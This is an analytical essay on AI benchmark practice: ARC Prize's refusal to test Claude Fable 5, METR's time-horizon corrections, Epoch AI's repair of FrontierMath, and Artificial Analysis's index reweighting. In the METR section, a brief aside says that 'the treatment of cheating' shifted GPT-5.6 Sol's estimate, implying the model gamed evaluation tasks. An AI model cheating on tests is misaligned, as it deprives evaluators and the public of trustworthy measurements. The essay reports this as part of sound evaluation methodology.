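Anthropic required all users of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. ARC Prize does not let developers keep data from its tests, so it declined to run Fable 5 on its hidden items. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize offered to post verified results if it could run the test without handing over the questions.

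ARC Prize already accepts some risk when it sends semi-private items to a developer's servers. Storing them there for a month adds to that risk, because someone could read them or accidentally include them in training data. Later scores on the same items would then be suspect, and ARC Prize would have to replace the items. It might not notice the leak. One warning sign is a shrinking gap between scores on public and semi-private items, but that can have other causes. Similarly, METR runs open models only through providers that can guarantee they will keep no data from its private tasks.

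There are also reasons to think ARC Prize was too strict. A developer can store prompts without training on them. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI both tested Fable 5 and published their results. The Decoder reports that Fable 5 roughly tied with Opus 5 on Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, so at least one owner of hidden items was willing to test the model. An evaluator can also run only the public items and label the score accordingly. That reveals nothing new to the developer, although the model may have seen the items in training.

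The refusal was still reasonable. ARC Prize's policy sets the same condition for all developers, and it tested Opus 5 the following month, so it was objecting to the retention rule and not to Anthropic. It is unclear whether ARC Prize ever obtained a verified score for Fable 5. The Decoder reported in a headline that Opus 5 beat Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3, which implies that a score for Fable 5 existed by then, but not that ARC Prize had verified it. ARC Prize does not appear to have published a score for Fable 5.1 or 5.2.

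### The costs of a flawed number and of silence

A flawed number is hard to take back because other people copy it. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes METR's chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes how often researchers, engineers and businesspeople repost screenshots of the chart, which METR can't update when it corrects its own page.

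Warnings also get lost when others copy a score. In June 2026 Epoch listed METR's highest time horizon, probably for Mythos Preview, as 17 hours 25 minutes, which looks far more precise than "at least 16 hours". An evaluator who wants others to treat a score as a lower bound should mark it as one in the downloadable data.

Yet even an uncertain estimate can be useful to a careful reader. In January Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of it being below 15 hours. After METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, she decided her forecasts were much too conservative, although she did not take the number literally. The estimate for Mythos Preview in May supported her change of mind. If METR had waited for a narrower interval, she would have kept a worse forecast for longer.

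Holding back a score also favours whoever has already published one, usually the developer. OpenAI's o3 score on FrontierMath, for example, had been public for four months before Epoch published its own. When the missing score measures a dangerous ability, people may take the lack of a warning as reassurance.

### How missing scores distort the rest

Suppose six models come out two months apart, with true time horizons of 4, 6, 8, 12, 20 and 30 hours, and the evaluator withholds every estimate above 16 hours. The four published figures average 7.5 hours, while all six average 13.3. When the sixth model comes out, the best published figure is still 12 hours, so progress seems to have stopped four months earlier. Listing the last two models as "at least 16 hours" would correct that impression but would still hide the growth from 20 to 30 hours.

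The evaluator withheld scores because they were high, so the published average is too low. If a staff shortage had instead made it skip two models chosen at random, the average would be less precise but not biased.

Access to models can also make the published results unrepresentative. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports since 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers, and the other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen. None covers a Google or xAI model, although METR has published time horizons for models from both companies. ARC Prize normally tests commercial models only if the provider earns more than $10 million a month, which keeps most small developers off its verified leaderboard.

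### Deciding what to publish

A flaw is a good reason to withhold a score only if it could change the conclusion readers draw. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time, which measures how fast time horizons are growing, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those task times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The data are therefore good enough to publish a trend, but a government should not base a rule on whether a model has passed exactly 16 hours.

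If the flaw could change the conclusion, it helps to know whether it makes the score too high or too low. METR could give a lower bound for Mythos Preview because the shortage of long tasks mainly hid how far above 16 hours the model might be. Often, though, some errors raise the score and others lower it. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed human attempts into account raises time horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR thinks its time horizons may be too high because its human times are probably too long, since its testers know less about each task than someone doing similar work in their job. When nobody knows which error is larger, a range represents the uncertainty more accurately than a bound.

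Whether to wait also depends on how long the fix will take. A check that takes a week or two is usually worth waiting for, especially if the evaluator announces that a result is coming. A better test can take much longer. METR published its measurements with longer tasks 28 weeks after it posted the 16-hour notice. Time horizons had been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America, and at that rate the longest would have tripled in those 28 weeks.

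How long an evaluator can wait before publishing a score depends on who will use it. Buyers comparing two similar models lose little if a score arrives two weeks late. A company or government deciding whether a powerful model is safe to release may have to act sooner, and an estimate that is too low could do more harm than one that is too high. These decision-makers need a cautious statement before they decide, even if the evaluator has no reliable number yet. METR's report on Sol met that need by presenting the three doubtful estimates alongside a judgment that the model was not far ahead of competing models.

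Declining to test is harder to justify, because it leaves readers with no evidence. It makes sense when running the test could do lasting damage, such as by exposing hidden items that the evaluator needs for other models. The evaluator should then state what would have to change before it would test the model, as ARC Prize did for Fable 5.

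## How to correct published scores after finding faulty questions

An evaluator that finds faulty questions in a published benchmark has to correct both the questions and the scores that depend on them. Epoch AI did this for FrontierMath in the first half of 2026. Scores rose so much that it is worth checking how much of the increase the corrections can explain.

### From 1 error in 20 to 42%

Mathematicians reviewed each FrontierMath problem before the benchmark launched in November 2024. Epoch then reviewed a random subsample again and found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. Besiroglu and colleagues considered this comparable to the error rate of ImageNet, a set of labelled images. They planned more reviews and bigger rewards for people who reported errors.

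In October 2025 Epoch AI said it had originally estimated the error rate at 7%. It knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and used 10% as a cautious assumption. The audit completed in June 2026 put the error rate at 42%.

A small sample alone can hardly explain the gap between 1 in 20 and 42%. If reviewers checked 40 problems and found two faulty, for example, the exact 95% confidence interval would run from 0.6% to 17%, well below 42%.

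Epoch added many problems after that review, so the comparison is rough, but the reviewers probably missed many faults. According to *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, in the newsletter abvx, many of the errors came from lost signs, off-by-one mistakes and slips in turning a correct solution into checking code. A reviewer who reads a solution and agrees with the idea can easily overlook a minus sign. A model that solves the problem from scratch gets a different number, which exposes the mistake.

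### The month before the new scores

Epoch AI disclosed errors in its FrontierMath benchmark before it had corrected them. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by 11 May 2026. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and promised updated scores on a corrected dataset after a thorough human review.

In its notice, Epoch didn't mention taking down the old scores or marking them individually. It probably left them up and relied on the notice as the warning, since it still keeps the old version online, labelled "v1, old". But its changelogs don't describe its charts between 11 May and 12 June, so this is an inference.

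Epoch was right to announce the problem early, because people went on quoting the scores during those 32 days. The notice would have been more useful if Epoch had added that the old scores were probably too low. If a third of the problems rejected correct answers, even a perfect model would score only about 67%, but few people who look up a score will work that out.

### Version 2

Epoch AI released the corrected benchmark on 12 June. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives separate counts for Tiers 1–3 (the main set) and Tier 4 (the hardest problems).

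| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share of version 1 with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |

The 42% is the 135 corrected problems plus the 12 removed ones, divided by the original 350. In May, the review had flagged a third, or about 117 problems. Either Epoch found some 30 more faulty problems in the following month, or its final count included less serious errors.

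Epoch could repair nearly all the faulty problems in Tiers 1–3, and removing the other five from a set of 300 hardly affects the benchmark. In Tier 4, it removed seven of the 19 faulty problems. Because that tier had only 50 problems, the removals could make it easier or harder overall, depending on which seven they were. The new scores come from the 285 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the 41 in Tier 4.

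Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest scores, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the faults as "small but critical errors" and reports that scores rose for all models while rankings stayed similar.

Rankings can stay similar even when scores rise by different amounts. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% on the old Tier 4 and 19.5% on the new one, while GPT-5.5 went from a reported 35% to about 73%. The gap between them grew from 22 points to more than 50.

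### Can the corrections explain GPT-5.5's rise?

abvx puts GPT-5.5's new Tier 4 score at about 72.5%. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts it at about 75%, a difference of one problem.

If none of the 19 faulty problems could earn a point in version 1, a model that solves 73% of sound problems would have scored 0.73 × 31/50, or about 45%. GPT-5.5 scored 35%, so the faults would explain 28 points of the 38-point rise and leave 10 unexplained.

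For GPT-5 Pro the same calculation works well. Its new score of 19.5% implies an old score of about 12%, very close to the 13% that Epoch had measured. (That is a weak test, since it rests on six problems in the old version and eight in the new one.)

Counting problems instead of percentages helps explain GPT-5.5's missing 10 points. A score of 35% on the 48 private problems in the old version is 17 correct answers, and 73% on the 41 in the new version is 30. If GPT-5.5 had failed all seven removed problems, removing them would raise its score to 17/41, or 41%. If it then solved all twelve corrected problems, it would reach 29/41, or 71%. One more correct answer would bring it to 73%.

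The corrections could therefore explain almost the whole rise, but only if GPT-5.5 solved nearly every corrected problem and about 60% of the unchanged ones. The 45% estimate assumes that the model did equally well on both groups of problems.

There is good reason to expect GPT-5.5 to do better on the corrected problems. A model can most easily expose a wrong answer key on a problem it can solve, so an AI-assisted review will tend to find faults in those problems. abvx writes that GPT-5.5 reportedly found many of the errors. If so, the problems Epoch corrected were partly selected for GPT-5.5's ability to solve them. The audit would have been more likely to miss wrong keys on problems that no model could solve, and those keys would have lowered the new scores too.

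Chance may also have contributed. If GPT-5.5 did equally well on changed and unchanged problems, it solved about 21 unchanged problems in the new run, compared with at most 17 in the old one. Suppose the model gets ten of those problems right half the time and always gives the same result on the rest. The difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of √(2 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 2.2 problems, so a gap of four would be unusual but not remarkable.

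The model may also benefit from clearer wording in a new run. Adding a missing assumption makes the intended answer the only correct one, but it may also point the model towards a method. The Decoder reports that the new runs used Epoch's standard harness at maximum reasoning effort. If the 35% came from a run at lower effort or in another harness, the change in settings could account for part of the rise.

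Epoch's pages for the old and new versions list the same prompt, 1,000,000-token limit and Python libraries, so these settings can't explain the change in scores if Epoch ran both tests. The pages also give the numbers of corrected and removed problems. They don't show how many corrections changed the wording and how many changed the answer key, or how many of GPT-5.5's new points came from corrected problems.

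Comparing GPT-5.5's scores on only the unchanged problems in the old and new runs would largely show why its overall score rose. If it solved 17 of them both times, the corrections explain the rise. Something else changed if it solved 17 in the first run and 21 in the second. Epoch could publish both scores without revealing any private problems.

### When to regrade and when to run the model again

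Regrading means marking a model's stored answers again with a corrected key or grader. It costs almost nothing, and it works even for models that their developers have since withdrawn. Because the answers stay the same, any change in the score comes from the correction. An evaluator can't regrade if it stored only "correct" or "incorrect" for each item. Epoch AI can because it keeps a detailed log of each run.

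| What was wrong | What to do |
|---|---|
| Answer key or grader | Regrade the stored answers |
| Wording of the question | Run the model again on that question |
| Question beyond repair | Remove it and recalculate the score |
| Required type of answer | Run the question again if the prompt states the type |
| Missing answer after a technical failure | Retry the question |
| Limit on tokens or time | Run the whole benchmark again |

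In January 2026, Epoch AI dealt with two faulty Tier 4 problems. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch regraded the stored answers and found correct ones from GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at three effort settings. The other had a faulty statement, so Epoch corrected it and reran the problem on every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved it.

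The 10% threshold saved money with little loss of accuracy, since one problem was worth 2 points and the weakest models were unlikely to solve it. Epoch chose which models to rerun by their overall score, not by whether they had failed that problem. Rerunning only failures gives models an extra chance. If a model solves each of ten problems half the time, it averages five correct answers in one run. If the evaluator keeps the successes and reruns the failures, the average rises to 7.5.

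A third problem, from the public set, had an error in its statement. Several models had correctly answered the question as written, but their answer, 281718171540, didn't match the key. Epoch corrected the statement. It could instead have kept the wording, changed the key to 281718171540, and regraded every old run without calling a model. That is a good option when the question as written is still sensible and about as difficult as the intended one. Epoch left the old scores on this problem unchanged because the public set is only for illustration.

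Changing a setting such as the token limit requires new runs, because stored answers don't show what a model would have done under the new setting. In October 2025, GPT-5 scored 25% on Tiers 1–3 and exceeded the token limit on 3% of the problems. With ten times the limit, it scored 29% and never exceeded it. Epoch AI raised the limit for all models the next month but reran only a selection of recent, strong ones.

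For version 2, Epoch ran at least some older models again. Its data file lists new Tier 4 runs of Gemini 3 Flash on 11 June and GPT-5 Pro on 12 June, the day Epoch released version 2. Some of the 135 corrected problems were probably reworded, and regrading old answers would not have been enough for those. But each new score mixes the effect of the corrections with ordinary variation between runs. Regrading the old answers to problems with unchanged wording would have separated the two.

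### Steps for correcting a benchmark

The FrontierMath case suggests an order of work for other evaluators.

1. Announce the fault once it is serious enough to change what readers conclude. Say how many items may be affected and whether the scores are likely to be too high or too low.
2. Freeze the old version. Keep an exact copy and stop adding scores to it, or models tested during the repair will need testing twice.
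3. Have people confirm the flags. Epoch waited for human review although it already believed that most flags were valid, and this protected it from replacing a correct key with a mistake that several models share.
4. Correct an item if its intended meaning is clear, and delete it if not. Publish both counts for each part of the benchmark, because deletions can change its difficulty.
5. Regrade or rerun every affected item under one rule for all models, including the items that a model had got right.
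6. Backfill older models, which means computing their scores on the new version, so that new models have something to compare with. This can continue after the release. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists GPT-5.4 Pro's version 2 scores, 59% on Tier 4 and 82% on Tiers 1–3, as new on 18 June.
7. Give the new version its own name, keep the old one online with a clear label, and record every change in a dated changelog.

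Small corrections also need a new version number. Epoch changed FrontierMath's to 1.1.4 after the January corrections, so readers who check the version can tell which scores include them.

Old descriptions stay in circulation after a benchmark is corrected. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), last updated on 1 August, still described a set of 300 problems seven weeks after Epoch had cut it to 295. The Decoder compared Fable 5's 88% with a score below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 in early 2026, which must come from the old version. If 38% of the problems were faulty, a model that deserved 16% would score about 10%. Anthropic's progress was therefore enormous on either version, but a smaller difference could vanish if both scores came from the same version. When evaluators release a new version, they should directly notify the sites that copy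 their data.

### Do corrections undermine earlier claims?

When a correction raises every score, people who relied on the old ones have reason to complain. abvx argues that some of the confidence in models' limitations rested on an imperfect measurement.

In an October 2025 analysis, Epoch AI pooled more than a hundred runs of various models and found that they had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once. It estimated that these models would not solve more than 70%, however many times they were run. After allowing 10% for faulty problems, it concluded that the models could not solve about 20% of the problems.

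The later changelog makes that conclusion doubtful. Epoch corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, so between 162 and 172 of the 290 private problems had no known fault, depending on how many of the 128 were among the ten public problems. If models had scored only on sound problems, the models of 2025 would already have solved almost all of them. They probably scored on some faulty ones too, since a model can sometimes guess a missing assumption or make the same mistake as the answer key. But errors in the benchmark very likely accounted for much of the apparent limit.

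Epoch picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none of them. Epoch took this as evidence that GPT-5 could not solve many more problems with more attempts. However, if the answer key for a problem were wrong, GPT-5's attempts would be marked as failures even when it found the right answer.

Correcting a benchmark can also change whether a forecast comes true. Epoch had projected that the best score on Tiers 1–3 would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. Fable 5 scored 87% on version 2, but on version 1 even a perfect model might have scored below 60%. Anyone who forecasts a benchmark score should therefore say in advance how to treat a corrected version.

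*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) describes an audit of six benchmarks in which physicists corrected wrong reference solutions and repaired or excluded flawed questions. After these corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's average over four runs rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam and from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark. Most of the audited answers that had been marked wrong reflected faults in the benchmark or its grading.

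Part of these rises may come from using a smaller set of questions, because the corrected scores cover only those the experts kept. An audit that concentrates on answers marked wrong will also add more points than it removes. The figure of 94.4% for a third benchmark, CritPt, is higher partly because it counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeded.

Leaving known errors in place would still have been worse. If models could not earn points on the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4, none could have scored above 62% on the old version, and the test would have stopped showing progress soon after GPT-5.5. On the corrected version, Epoch AI measured 95% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in September.

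Those scores are also evidence that the repair worked. A model can get 100% only if its answers match the key on every problem, so any error left in the key would have to be one the model also made. OpenAI has access to part of FrontierMath, so its model's perfect score is weaker evidence. Anthropic's model scored 95%, which also supports the conclusion that the repair worked.

A fairer criticism of Epoch is that the errors went uncorrected for up to 19 months while people used the scores to judge what AI could do in mathematics. Epoch has since started to audit benchmarks more widely. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) announced Benchmark Reviews, an initiative to give readers one consistent source of information on benchmark quality.

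## How to revise scores when the calculation or the mix of tests changes

A score can also change for reasons other than a faulty question. The evaluator may correct a mistake in the formula that turns passes and failures into a score, test models on a different set of tasks, or change the weights of the tests in a composite index. When the formula was wrong, the corrected score should replace the old one. Changing the tasks or weights is a choice rather than a correction, so the old score is still correct for the old tasks or weights, and readers may still need it.

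METR changed its tasks and corrected a formula in early 2026. Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index four times between June and October, and usually changed their weights too.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

The curve that METR fits to a model's results has the formula

P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*).

Here *t* is the task's length, measured as the time a skilled person would need, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, log is the natural logarithm, and σ turns any number into a probability. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the formula gives σ(0), which is 50%.

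METR fits *h* and β separately for each model, choosing the pair that makes the observed passes and failures most likely. It groups its tasks into about 80 families of similar tasks and weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a family with one task.

The same curve gives the horizon for any success rate *p* as *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β), which is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β) for 80%. Two models with the same 50% horizon can differ a lot in reliability. If that horizon is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours with a slope of 1, but only about 1.7 hours with a slope of 0.7. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of just under 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a slope of roughly 0.6.

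### The mistake METR corrected on 3 March 2026

Regularisation adds a penalty to a fit to discourage extreme values. METR's software used a penalty that grew with the square of the slope, β, which made every curve slightly too flat. METR had no good reason to pull the slopes towards zero. It fixed the mistake by raising the weight of the data relative to the penalty from 10 to 100,000, which left the penalty with no practical effect.

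A flatter curve raises the 50% point for a strong model and lowers it for a weak one. Suppose a strong model passes 80% of four-hour tasks, and the curve has to go through that point. The curve falls to 50% at 16 hours with a slope of 1, and at 18.7 hours with a slope of 0.9. For a weak model that passes 20% of four-hour tasks, the same change in slope lowers the 50% point from 60 minutes to 51.

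Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on those of earlier models. Earlier models have plenty of tasks on both sides of their horizon, so the data largely fix the 50% point whatever the slope. Recent models are close to the end of METR's task set, which has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so their horizons depend much more on the shape of the curve. (The earlier models' 80% horizons moved more.)

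METR could make this correction without running any model again because it had stored the results. The update log on METR's time-horizon page notes the correction in one line, without the size or direction of the change. The longer analysis, from later in March, explains the mistake and charts the old and new values for every model. But METR kept the name "Time Horizon 1.1" for both sets of values, so citations of early 2026 figures under that name also need a date. Epoch handled this better in January, when it gave FrontierMath a new version number after correcting just three problems.

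### What other reasonable calculations would give

After finding one mistake, METR checked how much its results depended on other choices. It looked most closely at Opus 4.6, which then had the longest time horizon and was the most sensitive to those choices.

| Change to the calculation | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count every task under 15 minutes as passed | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 9 |
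| Use only private tasks | Opus 4.6 falls from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min |
| Fit a different type of curve | Recent models fall by up to 35% |
| Treat tasks over 8 hours as 8-hour tasks | Recent models fall by 10% to 15% |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | Opus 4.6 falls to about 7 h 38 min |

Oddly, giving the model extra passes in the first row shortens its horizon. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there are extremely unlikely under it. Fitting the curve to those failures flattens it, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without them the curve is steeper, and Opus 4.6's 80% horizon almost doubles, to more than two hours. The measure can therefore fall when a model gets better at easy tasks, which is a defect, at least for models near the end of the task set.

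The private-task result depends on very few tasks. Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on several public research tasks, and removing them cut its horizon by 40%. For most other models, the change was within 5% to 10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. METR's explanation is that a handful of tasks can change a result this much.

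Of these choices, METR was least sure about the human times. It estimated that 80% of individual timings were within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of staff estimates were within a factor of four. The longest times in such noisy data are more likely to be too long than too short, which inflates the horizons of the best models. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This gave the 7 hours 38 minutes in the table, a 36% reduction, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

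Most of these alternatives lower the estimates for recent models, though they generally stay within METR's wide confidence intervals. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. (The treatment of cheating, which moved the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol even further, is another choice of this kind.)

The 20% correction was therefore smaller than the effect of several choices that METR left alone. METR was still right to correct the penalty immediately, because nobody had a reason to defend it. There is also a case for changing the type of curve, since using one slope for all models gave the best predictions, of the methods METR tried, for tasks left out of the fit. But METR now knows which models that change would help or hurt, so if it switches, it should present the result as a new version and show the old values beside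 it.

### New tasks in Time Horizon 1.1

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published on 29 January 2026, enlarged the task set from 170 to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the description or human completion time of 53 others, which left 102 of the 228 tasks unchanged. METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect.

The announcement gives the old and new 50% horizons for several models.

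| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | +55% |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 h 26 min | 1 h 41 min | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |

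These figures predate the March correction, so METR's current values for the strongest models should be somewhat lower.

The trend became steeper because the horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as 20% faster progress, based on the reduction in doubling time. Horizons grew by a factor of 4.6 per year under the old version and 6.9 under the new one. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but both trends use the old values for the earliest models.

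The models did not change between the two versions. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the new version measures a slightly different quantity. The new doubling time is just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, but the two versions should have agreed more closely than that, because they share many tasks and the interval allows for an entirely new set.

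METR did a good job of separating the effect of the new tasks from that of the new software. It ran the old tasks with five models in both Vivaria, the old program, and Inspect, the new one. Switching to Inspect lowered Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 289 minutes to 270, and switching to the new tasks then raised it to 320, though both differences include chance variation between runs. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old tasks in Vivaria than in Inspect. When METR ran the new tasks in both programs with three models, the results were almost the same. Overall, the tests suggest that the software was a minor cause of the change in scores.

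METR retested only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed a different harness, and some had never been close to the leading models. Filling the gaps with old values can mislead readers. Grok 4, for example, had a horizon of 109 minutes in version 1.0 and had no new value in January. It was 21% behind GPT-5's old value of 138 minutes, but would seem to be 49% behind if compared with GPT-5's new value of 214 minutes.

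METR itself left at least one outdated score in place. After its May update, the questions and answers on its time-horizon page still gave GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which matches the version 1.0 figure.

The added long tasks narrowed the confidence intervals for strong models. But of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had measured human completion times for only five, and the rest are estimates. In the old version, it had measured six of 14. The intervals don't account for errors in the human times, so some of the apparent gain in precision may not be real.

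### How new weights can reverse a ranking

A composite index multiplies each test's score by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an index has only two tests, coding and document analysis.

| Model | Coding | Documents | Index, 60% coding | Index, 40% coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 68 | 62 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 64 | 66 |

Model A leads by four points when coding counts for 60% of the overall score, and model B leads by four when it counts for 40%. They tie at 50%. The models' answers are the same in all three cases. Both the 60% and 40% weights are reasonable, since a software company would prefer coding to count for more and a law firm would prefer it to count for less.

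### Artificial Analysis's revisions and GPT-6 Astra

Some new versions change the ranking only slightly. On 6 August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1 of its Intelligence Index. It kept the weights, changed the language models that grade three of the tests, and updated the tasks and grader of a fourth. Those four tests made up 44% of the index under the weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) had published in June, but most models' scores changed by less than a point, and Claude Opus 5 stayed first with 63. The largest change, a gain of 2.7 points for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, is enough to change a model's place when its rivals are a point or two apart.

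The next version attracted far more attention. On 3 September, the day OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis gave the model 61 points. The programmer Simon Willison, who quoted the company's text on his blog that day, reported that Astra was level with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but behind Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3 and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Willison, 2026).

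On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2. Fable 5.1 was still first, but Astra was now second, four points ahead of Sol. This table shows the weights before version 4.2, in version 4.2, and in version 5.0, which followed in October.

| Test | Versions 4.1 and 4.1.1 | Version 4.2 | Version 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (office tasks) | 20% | 10% | – |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 16% | 10% | 10% |
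| τ³-Banking (customer support) | 14% | 5% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge and false answers) | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8% | 10% | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 6% | – | – |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 6% | 5% | – |
| CritPt (physics research) | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | – | 15% | 15% |
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | – | 10% | 5% |
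| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | – | – | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (software changes) | – | – | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | – | – | 15% |

(Version 5.0 uses newer editions of several tests that keep their place in the table.)

By a rough calculation from published results, the two new tests account for only about 1.1 points of Astra's four-point lead over Sol. Astra scored five percentage points higher on GDP.pdf, which has a 10% weight, so that difference adds 0.5 index points. It was also about 85 points ahead on AA-Briefcase, which uses Elo ratings, a scale derived from head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis now converts a 2,000-point Elo range to a scale of 0 to 100%, so this lead adds about 0.6 index points.

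The old tests contributed more. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% on AA-Omniscience, compared with 92% for Sol, and that its accuracy was four points higher. Under the old weights, this gave Astra an advantage of about 2.0 index points. Since the two models tied overall, Astra must have trailed Sol by about two points on the other tests. These included GDPval-AA, which then had the largest weight and on which Astra did worse than Sol.

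Version 4.2 halved the weight of GDPval-AA and raised the advantage from AA-Omniscience to about 2.5 points. AA-Omniscience and the new tests together account for 3.6 of the four points, so the remaining old tests must have gone from a loss of about two points to a small gain. Rounding could change these results by up to a point, but changes to the existing tests and their weights evidently mattered more than the new tests.

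Artificial Analysis released the new tests and weights together with two sensible corrections, so it is hard to tell which change moved each model's score. It corrected 16 answer keys on AA-LCR, and it raised SciCode's time limit for grading from 60 seconds to 300 so that slow but correct programs would pass.

### Did Artificial Analysis change the index because of Astra?

Some online commentators suspected that a new flagship model's tie with its predecessor had made the index look wrong, and that the company had therefore rushed out a version closer to people's expectations. Others agreed that the old index had become poor but objected to changing it after seeing the result.

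Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that another composite index, Epoch's, put Astra first with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 164 and Sol with 162. This gave the sceptics a reason to think the old result was embarrassing, but it also supports the company's claim that the revised index was an improvement. The support is limited because Epoch's ranking depends on the mix of tests too. On software engineering alone, Epoch had Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra by 167 to 164.

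Artificial Analysis said in the announcement that it had been preparing version 5 for months and had "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable during major launches. It said it then brought some changes forward because models had advanced so quickly in the preceding weeks. The company also said it wanted more private tests, and under its weights, tests with private questions or answers rose from 18% of the index to 40%.

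George Cameron, a co-founder of the company, denied on 14 September that the revision was a reaction to any particular event. He was responding to suspicion about a South Korean government competition that had used the index, as 장 (2026) shows in *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*, an interview for ZDNet Korea. His denial was general enough to cover Astra too, but he doesn't seem to have answered a question about Astra directly. He also said that the company applies the same method to every model, and that scores and ranks naturally change as the index keeps up with what models can do.

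Some of this can be checked. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks based on projects that last several weeks, and nobody could have built it overnight, so at least part of the revision was ready before Astra's score came out. The revision also left Anthropic's model in first place, which would be strange if the aim had been to please OpenAI. The company continued in the same direction with version 5.0, which dropped GDPval-AA altogether and kept the weight of AA-Briefcase at 15%.

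The choice of weights and release date is harder to check. A company that has stored all the test scores can try new weights in minutes. Version 5.0 also came after Astra, so it can't show what the plan was in August. The announcement links the timing to recent progress. Astra may well have influenced the timing without being the reason for the new tests, but the public record isn't enough to tell. A draft of the weights dated before 3 September would be much better evidence than a denial.

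### The current version

Artificial Analysis released version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index within days of version 4.2, with a harder edition of Terminal-Bench and a new test of business software. In *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*, it gave Astra and Fable 5.1 the same score, 53, and wrote that each change in versions 4.2 and 4.3 "stands on its own merits".

Version 5.0 followed on 27 October. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra scored 57 on it, one point behind Claude Opus 5.5, and the private share of the index rose to 60%. The current version, Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5.0.1, dates from November and combines nine tests. In the most recent change, the physics test was regraded after its creators improved the grader.

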